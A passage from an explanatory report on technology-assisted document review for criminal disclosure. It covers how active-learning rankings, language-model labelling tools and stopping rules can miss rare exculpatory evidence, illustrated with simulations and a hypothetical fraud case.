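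In S5, by contrast, the irrelevant documents sit in the middle, with the incriminating ones above them and the exculpatory ones to the left, so any line that includes both groups also includes many irrelevant documents. When the reviewers had found all the incriminating documents, most of the exculpatory ones were still unread. A team can then stop and miss them, or keep reading through many irrelevant documents. Two runs solved this problem in S7 because each had to separate only one group from the rest. Two runs were not enough in S8 because the exculpatory documents formed three groups around the irrelevant ones, and a single line could not include all three.

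Hartline and colleagues chose the positions of the clusters, and their choice is harsh in one respect. In all four data sets, the irrelevant documents lie closer to the incriminating ones than any exculpatory group does. In S3, for instance, the centre of the irrelevant documents is about 7 units from that of the incriminating ones, compared with about 12 for the exculpatory documents. The exculpatory documents therefore resemble the incriminating evidence less than ordinary office chatter does. That is plausible for the parents' evening, but not for an email that calls an invoice fake. Hartline and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which the two kinds of evidence overlap heavily, because they see no risk of suppression there.

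In another respect, the data make the task much too easy. "Rare" means one document in 160 in S3 and S4, but one in 100,000 in the fraud example. S4 succeeded because random selection soon found an exculpatory document, after which the software found the others. In the fraud case, reviewers would have to read about 69,000 random documents to have an even chance of finding one.

### Three changes to the workflow

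Hartline and colleagues first recommend that prosecutors run the tool separately for incriminating and exculpatory evidence. In the exculpatory run, only documents that help the defence count as positive, so the tool learns its weights from those documents and the invoices no longer dominate the ranking. Each run has its own stopping point, so the team can't end the search for exculpatory documents just because it has run out of incriminating ones.

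The second run need not take long. In *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (2016), Cormack and Grossman report that the labelling CAL needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant documents, and in their 2026 study they say that the size of the collection matters much less. If reviewers in the fraud case read a hundred irrelevant documents for each of the 40 exculpatory ones, they would add about 4,000 documents to the 400,000 they read anyway, which would take about 67 hours at a minute each. The ratio of a hundred to one is a guess, and this estimate leaves out the reading needed to find the first exculpatory document. Reviewers can also label each document for both runs when they read it, so that each run can use what they learn in the other.

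It would be dangerous to copy the simulations' rule for dividing reading time between the two runs. To compare two runs with a single run on one graph, Hartline and colleagues alternated between the two, giving more reading time to whichever was producing results. Each run starts with a weight of 1, the software chooses between them in proportion to their weights, and an irrelevant document reduces the weight of the run that suggested it. In a real case, the exculpatory run would probably begin with a string of irrelevant documents. If each one halved the run's weight, ten in a row would cut it to about a thousandth, and the run would almost stop while the incriminating run continued. It would be safer to reserve a minimum amount of reading for the exculpatory run.

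The second recommendation is to label exculpatory documents as positive whenever reviewers find them, even in a search for something else. This matters most where American law may forbid a separate search for them. Investigators with a warrant often copy a whole drive and sort it later. In 2003, US Army investigators who suspected a client of an accounting firm copied the firm's hard drives, which also held many other clients' records. Once investigators have identified the files that fall outside the warrant, the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, bars them from searching those files without a new one. Courts have not settled whether *Brady* still requires prosecutors to look there for evidence that helps the defence.

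One possible answer is the rule that Hartline and colleagues call the encounter rule, under which investigators must disclose any exculpatory documents they come across while sorting but may not look for more. They argue that courts adopting this rule should at least let investigators label such documents as positive. Otherwise the sorting would resemble S1, and each exculpatory document they came across would make similar ones harder to find. Positive labels would not solve the problem in S3, though, because reviewers can label only the documents they see.

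Third, Hartline and colleagues want prosecutors to buy tools with more flexible classifiers. One option is the support vector machine, which can add dimensions to the data so that a flat boundary separates groups that no straight line could separate before. Another is multicalibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the documents it scores at 0.3 are positive. Multicalibration also requires this within many subgroups, so that accurate scores for a large group don't hide poor ones for a small group.

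The version in the simulations starts with all the documents in one pile. It splits a pile in two whenever a simple classifier finds that the labelled positives are concentrated on one side. If there are too many piles, it merges those with similar shares of positives. Each pile's score is the share of positives among its labelled documents, and reviewers read next from the pile with the highest score. A small group of exculpatory documents can therefore get its own pile and score. In S6 the method found the exculpatory documents first. In S9 the discovery of exculpatory documents levelled off for a while as the method found incriminating ones, which could tempt a team to stop. According to Hartline and colleagues, using multicalibration in two separate runs removes that plateau.

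They also prove that if the positive documents form several clusters, and a straight line can separate each cluster from the irrelevant documents, the piles can sort the labelled documents with an error as small as the user chooses. The guarantee covers only documents that somebody has labelled. If nobody has read a document from a cluster, the method has no basis for putting that cluster in its own pile, so multicalibration doesn't solve the problem of the first example either.

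It is unclear how much flexible classifiers would help in practice. Real text has thousands of dimensions, one for each word, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in thousands. Hartline and colleagues accept that separate runs and multicalibration would then have limited benefit, although they expect the risks from labelling and rarity to remain. Grossman and Cormack (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review*, compared two CAL reviews of the same documents in Irish litigation. Their own tool, which uses logistic regression, a standard linear method, did better than a leading provider's support vector machine. The reviews also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that linear methods are better, but it suggests that buyers should test a flexible tool before paying for it.

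Hartline and colleagues used no real case files or commercial software, and they did not estimate how often the problem occurs. They argue that prosecutors should adopt the changes anyway because they are cheap, and that courts should encourage this by making prosecutors responsible for any exculpatory document in their possession, whether or not they know about it. The cost argument is convincing for separate runs and better labelling, since both use software that prosecutors already have and the worst likely outcome is some days of wasted reading. It is weaker for new software, which costs money, and multicalibration also involved more irrelevant reading even in the simulations.

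### Evidence from real documents

Cormack and Grossman (2015) studied a related worry more than a decade earlier in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. A large subject has several facets, or parts, and a review might reach high overall recall while missing one of them completely. Cormack and Grossman simulated CAL reviews with the evaluation toolkit from their 2014 comparison and measured recall for each facet. CAL efficiently reached high recall on every facet as well as on the subject as a whole. They concluded that the results "assuage the concern" that CAL might leave out identifiable categories of relevant documents.

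CAL can be expected to do this because, once reviewers have read everything in the easiest facet, the highest remaining scores belong to documents from the other facets, so the search moves on to them. S2 followed the same pattern, with the smaller group found later. But the facets were all parts of what the simulated reviewers were looking for. The finding therefore applies to a review that labels exculpatory documents as positive, and offers no assurance about one that labels them as negative. Also, a lawyer would see an alibi as a facet of a fraud case, but the software would treat an alibi email about a parents' evening as a different subject.

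Exculpatory documents can also be much rarer than the documents TAR had to find in early tests. Much of the early evidence for TAR comes from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search experiments run by the US standards institute. According to Cormack and Grossman, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the 569,034 emails in that collection were relevant, depending on the topic. Even the rarest topic thus had about 1,700 relevant emails for the software to learn from, whereas the fraud example has 40 exculpatory documents in a collection seven times as large.

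*Is there something I'm missing?* (2020) tested whether a review that finds about 80% of the relevant documents misses whole topics. It used topic modelling, in which software groups documents by words that tend to occur together. The documents that the review found covered all the topics. In the CAL experiment, the 314 relevant documents that the review missed covered 92% of the topics between them, so most of what they dealt with also appeared in the documents it found. This is reassuring for a company in a civil dispute, where one email about a price change may be much like another, but less so for a defendant who may need one particular email. Topic modelling is also bad at detecting the loss of that email, because a single email about a parents' evening, for example, will rarely form its own topic.

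An older experiment had a worse result. In *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) studied the "missed cluster effect", in which the software settles early on a boundary around one group of relevant documents and never samples the others. In earlier work on Reuters news stories, they had found that about a third of the relevant stories were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

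In the new experiment, the researchers tested 43 news categories, starting each search with five relevant and five irrelevant stories. For one category, a classifier trained on every available label had a recall of 77%, while active learning reached only 54% after 200 rounds. In four other categories, 200 rounds found at most two relevant stories beyond the original five, and the resulting classifiers had a recall of zero on the test stories. The researchers then tried restricting later sampling to stories containing at least one of ten characteristic words. This produced an average relative increase in recall of about 5%, but made no difference in the small categories.

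These searches sampled borderline documents, so the figures don't apply to CAL. In CAL, reviewers read from the top of the ranking and can reach a second group once the first runs out, but only if they keep reading long enough. In *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), the last relevant documents sometimes came after long stretches of irrelevant ones, and the automatic stopping rule ended the search too soon.

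On balance, the research on real documents suggests that CAL handles varied material well if reviewers label all of it as positive and each kind is reasonably common. None of the studies tests CAL on a handful of exculpatory documents in a criminal case, and the failures in the small Reuters categories are a reason not to assume that the good results would carry over to one.

### Starting an exculpatory run without an example

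An exculpatory run needs something to start from, but the team may not have any exculpatory documents at first. Reading at random is hopeless when only one document in 100,000 is exculpatory, so the team can give the software a substitute for the first exculpatory document.

A plain description of the evidence may be enough to begin training. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, designed a form of CAL that can start from a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document. The software can treat the description as the first relevant document, rank the collection by it and then learn from the reviewers' labels as usual. In tests on legal data, Reuters news categories and two other collections, this design did better than their earlier version of CAL on the vast majority of topics. It has an advantage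 over a keyword search because the model can learn words missing from the description as soon as reviewers label a few real documents.

"Anything that helps the defence" is too vague to serve as a description, because such documents have so little vocabulary in common. The team can work instead from a list of typical kinds of exculpatory evidence and write a description for each. In the case of the finance manager, the list might look like this:

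| Kind of evidence | What the description might mention |
|---|---|
| Alibi | Appointments, travel, calls and receipts around the time of each approval |
| Another person's guilt | Shared passwords, a colleague using the manager's computer, private contact between a colleague and the supplier |
| No dishonest intent | Questions about whether an invoice is genuine, requests for advice, reports to a superior |
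| Coercion | Threats, pressure to approve quickly, warnings about his job |
| Witness bias | Grievances against the manager, disputes over pay or promotion, promises of leniency |

S8 gives a reason to run each description as a separate search. One run could not cover three scattered groups efficiently, but a straight line could separate each group from the irrelevant documents. Separate runs should therefore work more like S7, and they need no special software. The drawback is the extra reading at the end of each run. If a team stops only after 1,000 irrelevant documents in a row, five runs will require reading at least 5,000 documents, which is still a small share of the 400,000. For an alibi, a date filter may be simpler than any ranking. The team could read everything the manager sent or received in the hours around each approval.

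Invented examples are more specific than a description. A reviewer or a language model writes an email that would help the defendant if it were real, and the software searches for real emails like it. Researchers in other fields have also used invented examples to start active learning. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) trained a model on artificial pairs of Latin passages before anyone had labelled a real pair. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), a software engineering paper, gave a language model a few good and bad examples and had it generate new ones.

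A language model can also choose real documents for people to label first. In *ActiveLLM* (2024), GPT-4 picked the first 50 texts in a standard classification test. This improved accuracy, but only until people had labelled about 100 texts. Both classes were common in that test, so any first selection would soon have led to examples of each. When exculpatory documents are extremely rare, a poor first selection may mean that the tool never finds one, so the choice probably matters much more when searching for them than it did in that test.

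Invented emails tend to be too explicit. A language model might write "I could not have approved the payment because I was at my daughter's school", while the real message reads "running late, see you at the school at 7". Several short examples in different styles are better than a single polished one, and the team should remove the invented emails from the training set when it has real documents to replace them. The team also has to keep them out of the evidence database, or an invented alibi could end up on a schedule of unused material.

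The best source is the defence. In the Crown Court, which tries serious cases in England and Wales, the defendant must serve a defence statement that sets out the nature of the defence, the facts in dispute and the details of any alibi. In the manager's case, it would say that someone else used his login and that he was at the school that evening, which supplies a name, a place and a time. American prosecutors usually get less, though federal rules let them ask for notice of an alibi. Defence lawyers could also write the descriptions if they are willing to reveal what they are looking for. The SFO did something similar in the G4S case when it invited defence lawyers to propose search terms.

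A defence statement arrives only after the prosecution's first round of disclosure, so the first exculpatory runs have to rely on descriptions and invented examples. The team should run the search again when the statement comes in. It also has to revisit its old labels. A reviewer who opened the email about the parents' evening in the first month will have labelled it negative, and CAL doesn't show reviewers the same document twice. Unless the team removes those labels from the exculpatory run and re-ranks the documents, the email will stay among the rejects and similar documents will rank lower.

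## Choosing who labels the documents: people, language models or both

A good ranking brings the email about the parents' evening to a reader, who must still recognise that it could help the defendant. In continuous active learning (CAL), the tool also learns from the reader's label, so a wrong label can push similar documents down the ranking. Until recently the readers were always people, but a prosecutor can now use a language model instead, or use both.

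### Human reviewers

Lawyers usually compare a new tool with manual review, on the assumption that a person who opens a document will label it correctly. Researchers have tested that assumption by having different people label the same documents. They measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both people mark relevant divided by the number at least one of them marks relevant. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents relevant and 50 of those are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33.

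For *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two new teams label documents that a company had already reviewed for a US Justice Department merger inquiry. Each team's overlap with the original review was only about 0.16, according to Cormack and Grossman. At that rate, two reviewers who each marked 100 documents would have 28 in common. Retired analysts in another experiment reached 0.30 and 0.35. Even when the same person, a state archivist, labelled the same records twice, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the question.

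Some disagreement between labelers is carelessness and some is honest difference of opinion. Voorhees (2000) found in *Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that replacing one person's labels with another's changed the scores of search systems but hardly changed which system scored higher. Imperfect labels can therefore still show which of two methods is better at the same task.

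The best-known comparison of people with technology-assisted review (TAR) is Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, which used five topics from the 2009 TREC experiments. On average, TAR found 77% of the relevant documents with 85% precision, while manual reviewers found 59% with 32% precision. A year later Andrew Peck, a US magistrate judge, cited studies of this kind in the first federal decision to approve TAR.

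Critics have good reasons to read the result narrowly. Grossman and Cormack picked the TAR entries they thought most likely to beat manual review, and most came from Cormack's own university team. The manual reviewers were law students and contract staff working without the quality checks of a well-run review. Only the TAR teams could appeal against labels they thought wrong before the final scoring. People also read many of the documents in the TAR entries. The article shows that skilled people with good software beat an ordinary first reading, but it doesn't show that software beats careful lawyers.

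### How a language model labels documents

A team that uses aiR for Review, a language-model tool sold by Relativity, fills in a form instead of labelling examples. The form covers an overview of the case, the people and their aliases, important organisations and terms, and the criteria for relevance. The model then reads the text of one document at a time and returns a score from 0 (junk) through 2 (borderline) to 4 (highly relevant), usually with its reasons and the passages it relied on. A score of −1 means that the tool failed to analyse the document.

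Ahmadia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend testing the model's instructions before the full run. The team tries them on a small, varied sample, compares the model's labels with an expert's, and rewrites the instructions that caused disagreements. It then measures recall and precision on a fresh random sample and runs the model on all the documents only if the results are good enough. This is an advantage over manual review, where the team has paid for most of the reading before it can measure recall or precision.

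According to Ahmadia and colleagues, about 1,000 documents are typically enough for that sample if relevant documents are reasonably common. Exculpatory documents are far too rare for a sample of that size, so the team would have to test its instructions for identifying them on planted documents instead.

### Measured recall

Two 2026 studies, both by the US law firm Redgrave, give figures for aiR on legal documents. The first, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026), used 1,600 emails and attachments from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Keeling and colleagues understood the tool to be running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that newer models have long since surpassed. Two lawyers who had led the original review split the sample between them and labelled it again to provide the reference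 labels.

The second study used the 45,004 opioid industry documents described earlier. It compared aiR with a managed review, in which Relativity's ranking tool served documents to 24 people. A subject-matter expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing any other labels and marked 73 as relevant. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on compliance with federal rules; merely mentioning opioids was not enough.

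| Study and method | Reference labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, aiR, borderline documents excluded | Two lawyers | 84% | 85% |
| Subpoena, aiR, borderline documents included | Two lawyers | 96% | 58% |
| Opioid, aiR, borderline documents included | One expert | 88% | 29% |
| Opioid, ranking tool and 24 people | One expert | 64% | 39% |

In the subpoena study, the model labelled only 10 of the 559 relevant documents "not relevant". It labelled another 69 borderline and 2 junk, and it failed to process 9. If the team had also read all 384 documents that were borderline or failed, it would have seen 98% of the relevant ones. Of the 16 documents the model failed to process, 9 were relevant, so treating a failure as "not relevant" is a needless risk.

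Precision would be well below 85% in a typical fraud case because a smaller share of the documents would be relevant. Relevant documents made up 35% of the subpoena sample, compared with 5% in the fraud example. The model wrongly flagged about 8% of the irrelevant documents in the sample. If it did the same with the 3.8 million irrelevant documents in the fraud example, it would flag about 310,000 of them along with 168,000 relevant ones, and precision would be about 35%.

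The opioid result appears to favor the language model, but Cormack and Grossman object that the two recall figures measure different things. The managed review got credit for a document only if the ranking tool served it and a person then accepted it, whereas the language model got credit for everything it flagged, with nobody checking. Keeling notes in *Results Are In* that the language model's review also took only 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the human team.

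The gap in recall disappears when the two methods are compared on equal terms. The ranking tool had shown human reviewers 97% of the relevant documents, although it did so by showing them three quarters of the collection, and they then rejected about a third of the relevant ones. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the language model's choices that the same reviewers had accepted, its recall fell from 88% to about 60%. The weak point in the managed review was the reviewers' reading, or at least their idea of relevance, which differed from the expert's.

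Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of classifier on 2,000 of the human team's labels. It roughly matched the language model and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer once the text had been converted to numbers. Its labels overlapped with the expert's by 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the human team's, perhaps because a classifier learns what many labels have in common and is less affected by individual mistakes. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they have an interest in the result.

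When the researchers showed the expert the language model's reasons for flagging 151 documents he had rejected, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling treats the ten as documents the model helped the expert catch. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, replies that the expert may have been persuaded by fluent reasons, and that without a second expert nobody can tell whether he was. If the ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents.

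The vendor's own research gives a higher figure. In *Beyond the Bar*, researchers at Relativity and a partner company tested GPT-4 in a live legal matter, and Keeling and colleagues cite its results as 96% recall and 60% precision. Redgrave is not the vendor, but Keeling promoted the opioid study on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) also shows that an e-discovery company, which calls itself a "neutral participant", helped to run the study. Cormack and Grossman's re-analysis is academic but relies on Redgrave's data. They add that the results may not carry over to an unpublicised case, because the opioid litigation was so widely reported.

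These studies show that a language model can apply a complicated definition of relevance about as well as a team of contract reviewers. None of them measured recall for exculpatory documents, and no one has yet tested whether a model would recognise an alibi in a message about a school.

### Where language-model review goes wrong

The most serious failure in a criminal case would come from the team's own instructions. If the team tells the model to find documents about false invoices from a particular supplier, a model that labels the parents' evening email "not relevant" has followed its instructions correctly. Adding "and anything that helps the defence" is as vague here as it is in a CAL search, so the instructions need the same list of specific kinds of exculpatory evidence. The model itself may also be biased. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) studies prosecutorial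 bias in AI legal analysis and calls for evaluation protocols for such tools.

A language model can also repeat the same mistake across many documents. In the subpoena study, the model at first relied too heavily on certain industry terms as signs of relevance. The lawyers rewrote the instructions, tested another 50 documents and found that it now relied too heavily on a single keyword. One person might make the same mistake, but 24 people are unlikely to all make it consistently. Suppose ten emails mention that colleagues shared the manager's login. If ten people read one each and independently miss 41% of what they should find, as in the 2011 comparison, the chance that they miss all ten is about one in 7,000. A model that misunderstands the first email will probably misunderstand the rest. But if somebody notices the problem, one correction to the instructions can fix all ten.

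Changing the instructions' wording or the model version can shift labels across the whole collection. In the fraud case, an update that changed 1% of the labels would affect 40,000 documents. Ahmadia and colleagues note that the same model's results vary slightly between runs, though they consider a properly configured model more consistent than a human team. They advise teams to consider testing again whenever the instructions, the model or the mix of documents changes. An agency that buys the tool as an online service should therefore record which version labelled each document.

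Long email threads are hard to label because one helpful sentence may sit among fifty irrelevant messages, and because tools limit how much text they accept. The subpoena study left out files with more than 150 kilobytes of text, and the tool still rejected eight documents under that cutoff as too long. Splitting a thread can make it short enough for the tool but can also separate a question from its answer.

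A language model depends on the team to explain code words. The conspirators in the fraud example call the payments "the parcel", and a model that hasn't been told this will probably take an email about a parcel to be about a delivery. The same applies to a private nickname for the colleague who used the manager's login. CAL can learn such words from reviewers' labels, but for a language model, someone has to notice them and add them to the instructions.

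Images and audio often never reach the model. The tool in the subpoena study worked only on extracted text, so it couldn't detect whether someone had ticked a box on a checklist. For an issue documented mostly in spreadsheets and charts, it initially flagged only 13 of the 57 documents that people had tagged. About 6% of the documents were unsuitable for the tool, mostly because they had no text, too little or too much. In the fraud case, the same share would be 240,000 documents. Newer models can read images and transcribe speech, but that helps only if the review software passes them the original files. In a case built on seized phones, photographs and voice messages may matter more than emails.

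Some documents help the defence only in combination. A reviewer would recognise the email confirming a 7 p.m. appointment as an alibi only if they knew that the manager's login approved an invoice at 7.15. The tool in the subpoena study read each document alone, without its date field, attachments or linked documents. When asked for material from 2023, it found all of it, but only 18% of the documents it flagged were from that year. Keeling and colleagues suggest filtering by date first and joining the text of related documents. In the manager's case, the team could also put the approval times in the tool's instructions. Human teams have the same weakness when one person reads the email and another reads the login records.

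### What prosecutors and defence lawyers do now

Jenia Iontcheva Turner, an American law professor, surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers about AI in their work. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), both groups use AI cautiously, mostly for tasks where they think little can go wrong or where human review can reduce the risk. Turner attributes this caution to their awareness of the consequences. A prosecutor who relies uncritically on AI that misses exculpatory evidence can violate the defendant's right to due process, and a defence lawyer who does the same may be providing constitutionally ineffective assistance.

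Companies that sell AI report more enthusiasm for it among lawyers. In Rev's *Study: Defense Attorneys Find AI Analysis Superior*, 71% of defence lawyers said they had used AI in criminal defence work. The two surveys are compatible, since the 71% includes lawyers who have used AI only once, for example to transcribe a recording. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that a district attorney in Texas uses AI to summarise handwritten documents, translate Spanish and condense social media data, while the Los Angeles public defender uses it to extract information from police reports.

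Prosecutors should not count on the defence to catch what they miss. *Data Show that Many Defense Attorneys Skip Reviewing Discovery Evidence* (Braun, 2026) describes a study by Braun, Turner and Ronald Wright, which found that many defence lawyers never look at the evidence prosecutors send them.

In England and Wales, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) has tried TAR on a live criminal case. Rigby (2025), then Solicitor General, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Serious Fraud Office*, that the trial had shown TAR "could help meet legal disclosure obligations more efficiently". Officials still decided what was relevant and what to disclose, and the SFO planned to use TAR in more cases. The answer gave no recall figure and no comparison with manual review, so it is evidence only about speed. Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers* describes an earlier pilot in the Rolls-Royce investigation,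 which used AI to search an estimated 30 million documents for legally privileged material. That kind of search is easier in one respect, because communications with lawyers tend to share names and vocabulary.

The Fisher review described officers who work through a ranked list and label what they read. As Mondaq noted, it seemed to assume that they would eventually read every document. A bad ranking would then only delay the discovery of an exculpatory document, but a team that stops partway might never read it. The government has since accepted that nobody has to read everything by hand.

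### The human in the loop

Agencies often answer worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. McKinnon-Lower, a solicitor writing in the Law Gazette, recommends that a person always verify AI-assisted disclosure. Such checks catch wrongly flagged documents but miss those the tool sets aside. In the fraud example, the software flagged only 10 of the 40 exculpatory documents, so even reviewers who made no mistakes could have found at most a quarter of them.

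*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for legal drafting by AI. A lawyer can check a quotation in a draft, but nothing in the draft shows that a precedent is missing, so "review of the output cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". Missed evidence is easier to find in document review because the unflagged documents form a fixed set, but a person has to read a sample of them.

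People can supervise a tool well when they see the same material it does, but a reviewer who receives only the documents it flags can't catch the relevant ones it missed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court may give when the defendant doesn't respond. With its help, people spotted defects at least as well as before under six of seven requirements. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes.

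Human checking can cause more relevant documents to be missed. In the opioid study, the language model's recall fell from 88% to about 60% entirely because people rejected documents it had flagged. The gain in precision may justify that loss in a civil case, but in a criminal case a reviewer who hasn't been told about the manager's defence might reject an email that the model was right to flag.

### Choosing an arrangement

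Having only people read the documents makes sense for small cases and for material that software handles badly, such as handwritten notes or conversations full of private jokes. People can also follow a hunch from one document to another. In large cases, there are too many documents and reviewers disagree too much for manual review to serve as a gold standard.

Combining a ranking tool with human reading is the best-tested arrangement. It is cheap to run and can learn the vocabulary of the case, but it needs examples and tends to miss the kinds of documents its reviewers overlook. The opioid study suggests that spending money on briefing the readers could improve recall more than spending it on a better ranking.

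A language model can read all four million documents and look for several kinds of defence evidence at once, which would be too expensive for any human team. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the documents as possibly exculpatory, people would have 40,000 to check, a tenth of the 400,000 they read in the example. At a minute each, that would take about 670 hours. The price of the model's reading is harder to predict. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much it charges beyond the basic allowance. The main arguments against relying on a model alone are that it repeats its errors and that nobody has measured how often it recognises exculpatory documents.

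The strongest case is for having one person and one model read each document independently. In the opioid sample, the human reviewers accepted 66% of the documents that the expert thought relevant, the model flagged 88%, and both picked out about 60%. At least one of them therefore picked out about 94% (66 + 88 − 60). The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 87% to 98%, but even 87% is far above the 60% that both picked out. The gain depends on how the team handles disagreements. Two readers find more than either would alone if one vote is enough to send a document to a senior lawyer who knows the defence case, but less than either if a document needs both votes.

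This requires much extra reading. In the opioid sample, the two readers must have disagreed on between a tenth and a quarter of all documents. A prosecutor could reduce the reading by having people double-check only the documents they would read anyway, plus a random sample of the rest. Two models could cover the remainder, preferably models from different developers with separately written instructions, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

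To stay independent, readers should also label each document before seeing the model's label, because otherwise they may just agree with it. According to Mondaq, some police and prosecution software already follows this order, and sends a file back for another look if an officer marks it as not relevant but the tool marks it as relevant. Cameron's worry about persuasive reasons matters less here, because an officer who wrongly changes a "no" to a "yes" only adds a document for the prosecutor to consider. It would matter a great deal if the tool's reasons could also lead officers to change a "yes" to a "no". The team should therefore keep every document that a person has marked as helpful to the defence, whatever the model's label, until the prosecutor has applied the disclosure test to it.

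## Deciding when to stop the review

Reviewers can use a ranking to decide what to read next, but not when to stop. In the fraud example, the team read 400,000 documents, and the tool could have kept supplying batches until the team had read all four million. If the team had known that 200,000 were relevant, it could have counted those it had found and worked out how many were left. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) lists criminal investigations among the searches in which nobody knows beforehand how many documents are relevant. The team therefore needs a stopping rule, and relevant documents will go unread if the rule ends the review too early.

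### How the main rules work

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row. Bron and colleagues give 50 and 200 as typical numbers. Legal teams often look at whole batches instead. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), Yang, Lewis and Frieder tested an industry convention of stopping when a batch of 200 contains 20 or fewer relevant documents. The reasoning is economic, because the team is by then reading at least ten documents for each relevant one it finds, but the rule doesn't estimate how many relevant documents are left.

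The knee method comes from Cormack and Grossman's *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016). It plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve climbs steeply at first, then bends and flattens. The software locates the bend, or knee, and compares the slopes on either side of it:

ratio = (relevant documents per document read before the knee) ÷ (relevant documents per document read after it)

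The software adds one to the number of relevant documents found after the knee to avoid dividing by zero. The review stops once the team has read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio has reached either 156 minus the number of relevant documents found so far or 6, whichever is higher. If the knee in the fraud case came at 400,000 documents, 40% of the documents before it were relevant, and the review would stop when the share after it fell to about 6.7%.

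In Cormack and Grossman's target method, reviewers read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones, which they keep secret from the people running the search. The search ends when it has also found all ten. It could end with less than 70% of the relevant documents only if all ten happened to be among those it had found, which has a probability of about 3% (0.7¹⁰). The method therefore guarantees 70% recall with at least 95% confidence, whatever tool the team uses. If 5% of documents are relevant, reviewers need to read about 200 random documents to find the ten.

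*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) extends this to any recall target and sample size. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, a team must find all 14 documents in a sample of 14 relevant ones, 28 in a sample of 30, or 135 in a sample of 158. A larger sample takes more reading at the start but usually saves reading later, because the last of 14 documents may be very far down the ranking. In one news category, the worst case with a sample of 14 required fourteen times as much reviewing as the worst case with a sample of 30. The larger sample also leaves room for a labelling mistake.

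The CMH rule, named after Max Callaghan and Finn Müller-Hansen, needs no separate sample. It treats the most recently read documents as if they had come in random order. It calculates how likely the team would be to find so few relevant documents if the review were still short of its recall target, and stops the review when that probability falls below 5%. Reading in ranked order should turn up relevant documents faster than reading in random order, so the rule tends to stop the review later than necessary.

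### How the rules perform in tests

Cormack and Grossman tested the knee and target methods on 555 topics in eight collections. The knee method reached 70% recall on 93% of topics in one collection and on at least 98% in each of the others. It required far less reading than the target method when few documents were relevant. On one set of 249 topics, it required reading an average of 7,575 documents, compared with 169,907 for the target method. But Cormack and Grossman designed the knee method for their own ranking tool.

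Yang and colleagues got worse results when they simulated 450 reviews of Reuters news stories with a recall target of 70%. The knee method's typical error was about 18 percentage points. The batch convention was off by about 50 points, or 35 if the team waited for three more batches before stopping.

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison, *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, testing 15 stopping rules on 81 sets of documents that people had fully labelled, mostly abstracts for research reviews. The table gives some of their results for a recall target of 80%. The first two rules have no target.

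| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Recall that 90% of runs reached | Extra reading, as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed run of irrelevant documents | – | 34% | 0% | – |
| Knee method | – | 90% | 36% | – |
| Total estimated from a first random sample | 45% | 79% | 61% | 8% |
| Sample of known relevant documents (Lewis and colleagues' rule) | 1% | 97% | 88% | 42% |
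| CMH | 0% | 98% | 97% | 23% |

The knee results don't contradict Cormack and Grossman's, because Repke and colleagues used different ranking models, changed how the method smooths the curve and tried many settings. But they show that a prosecutor can't assume the method will work as well with another tool. One of Repke's co-authors helped invent CMH, but Yang and colleagues had also found that the knee rule overshot its target on average. At a 70% target, it required about 12 times the ideal amount of reading.

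Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, looked for the number of irrelevant documents in a row after which a reviewer could safely stop. In 35,000 simulations on five data sets, the longest gap between two relevant documents averaged 2% of the collection in one set and reached 61% in another. No single number worked for all five. They also tested a rule that estimates the total number of relevant documents from a first sample and stops the review once that many are found. It was reliable in only 2% of the simulations, and in one it missed 84 relevant studies. This rule would be unsuitable for exculpatory documents, because a first sample of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none. The estimated total would then be zero, and the search would stop immediately.

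### Why these rules fail for exculpatory documents

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) points out that current stopping rules count relevant documents regardless of what each one contains. In the fraud case, almost everything they count is incriminating or merely relevant. The curve flattens when those documents run out, whether or not 30 exculpatory documents remain.

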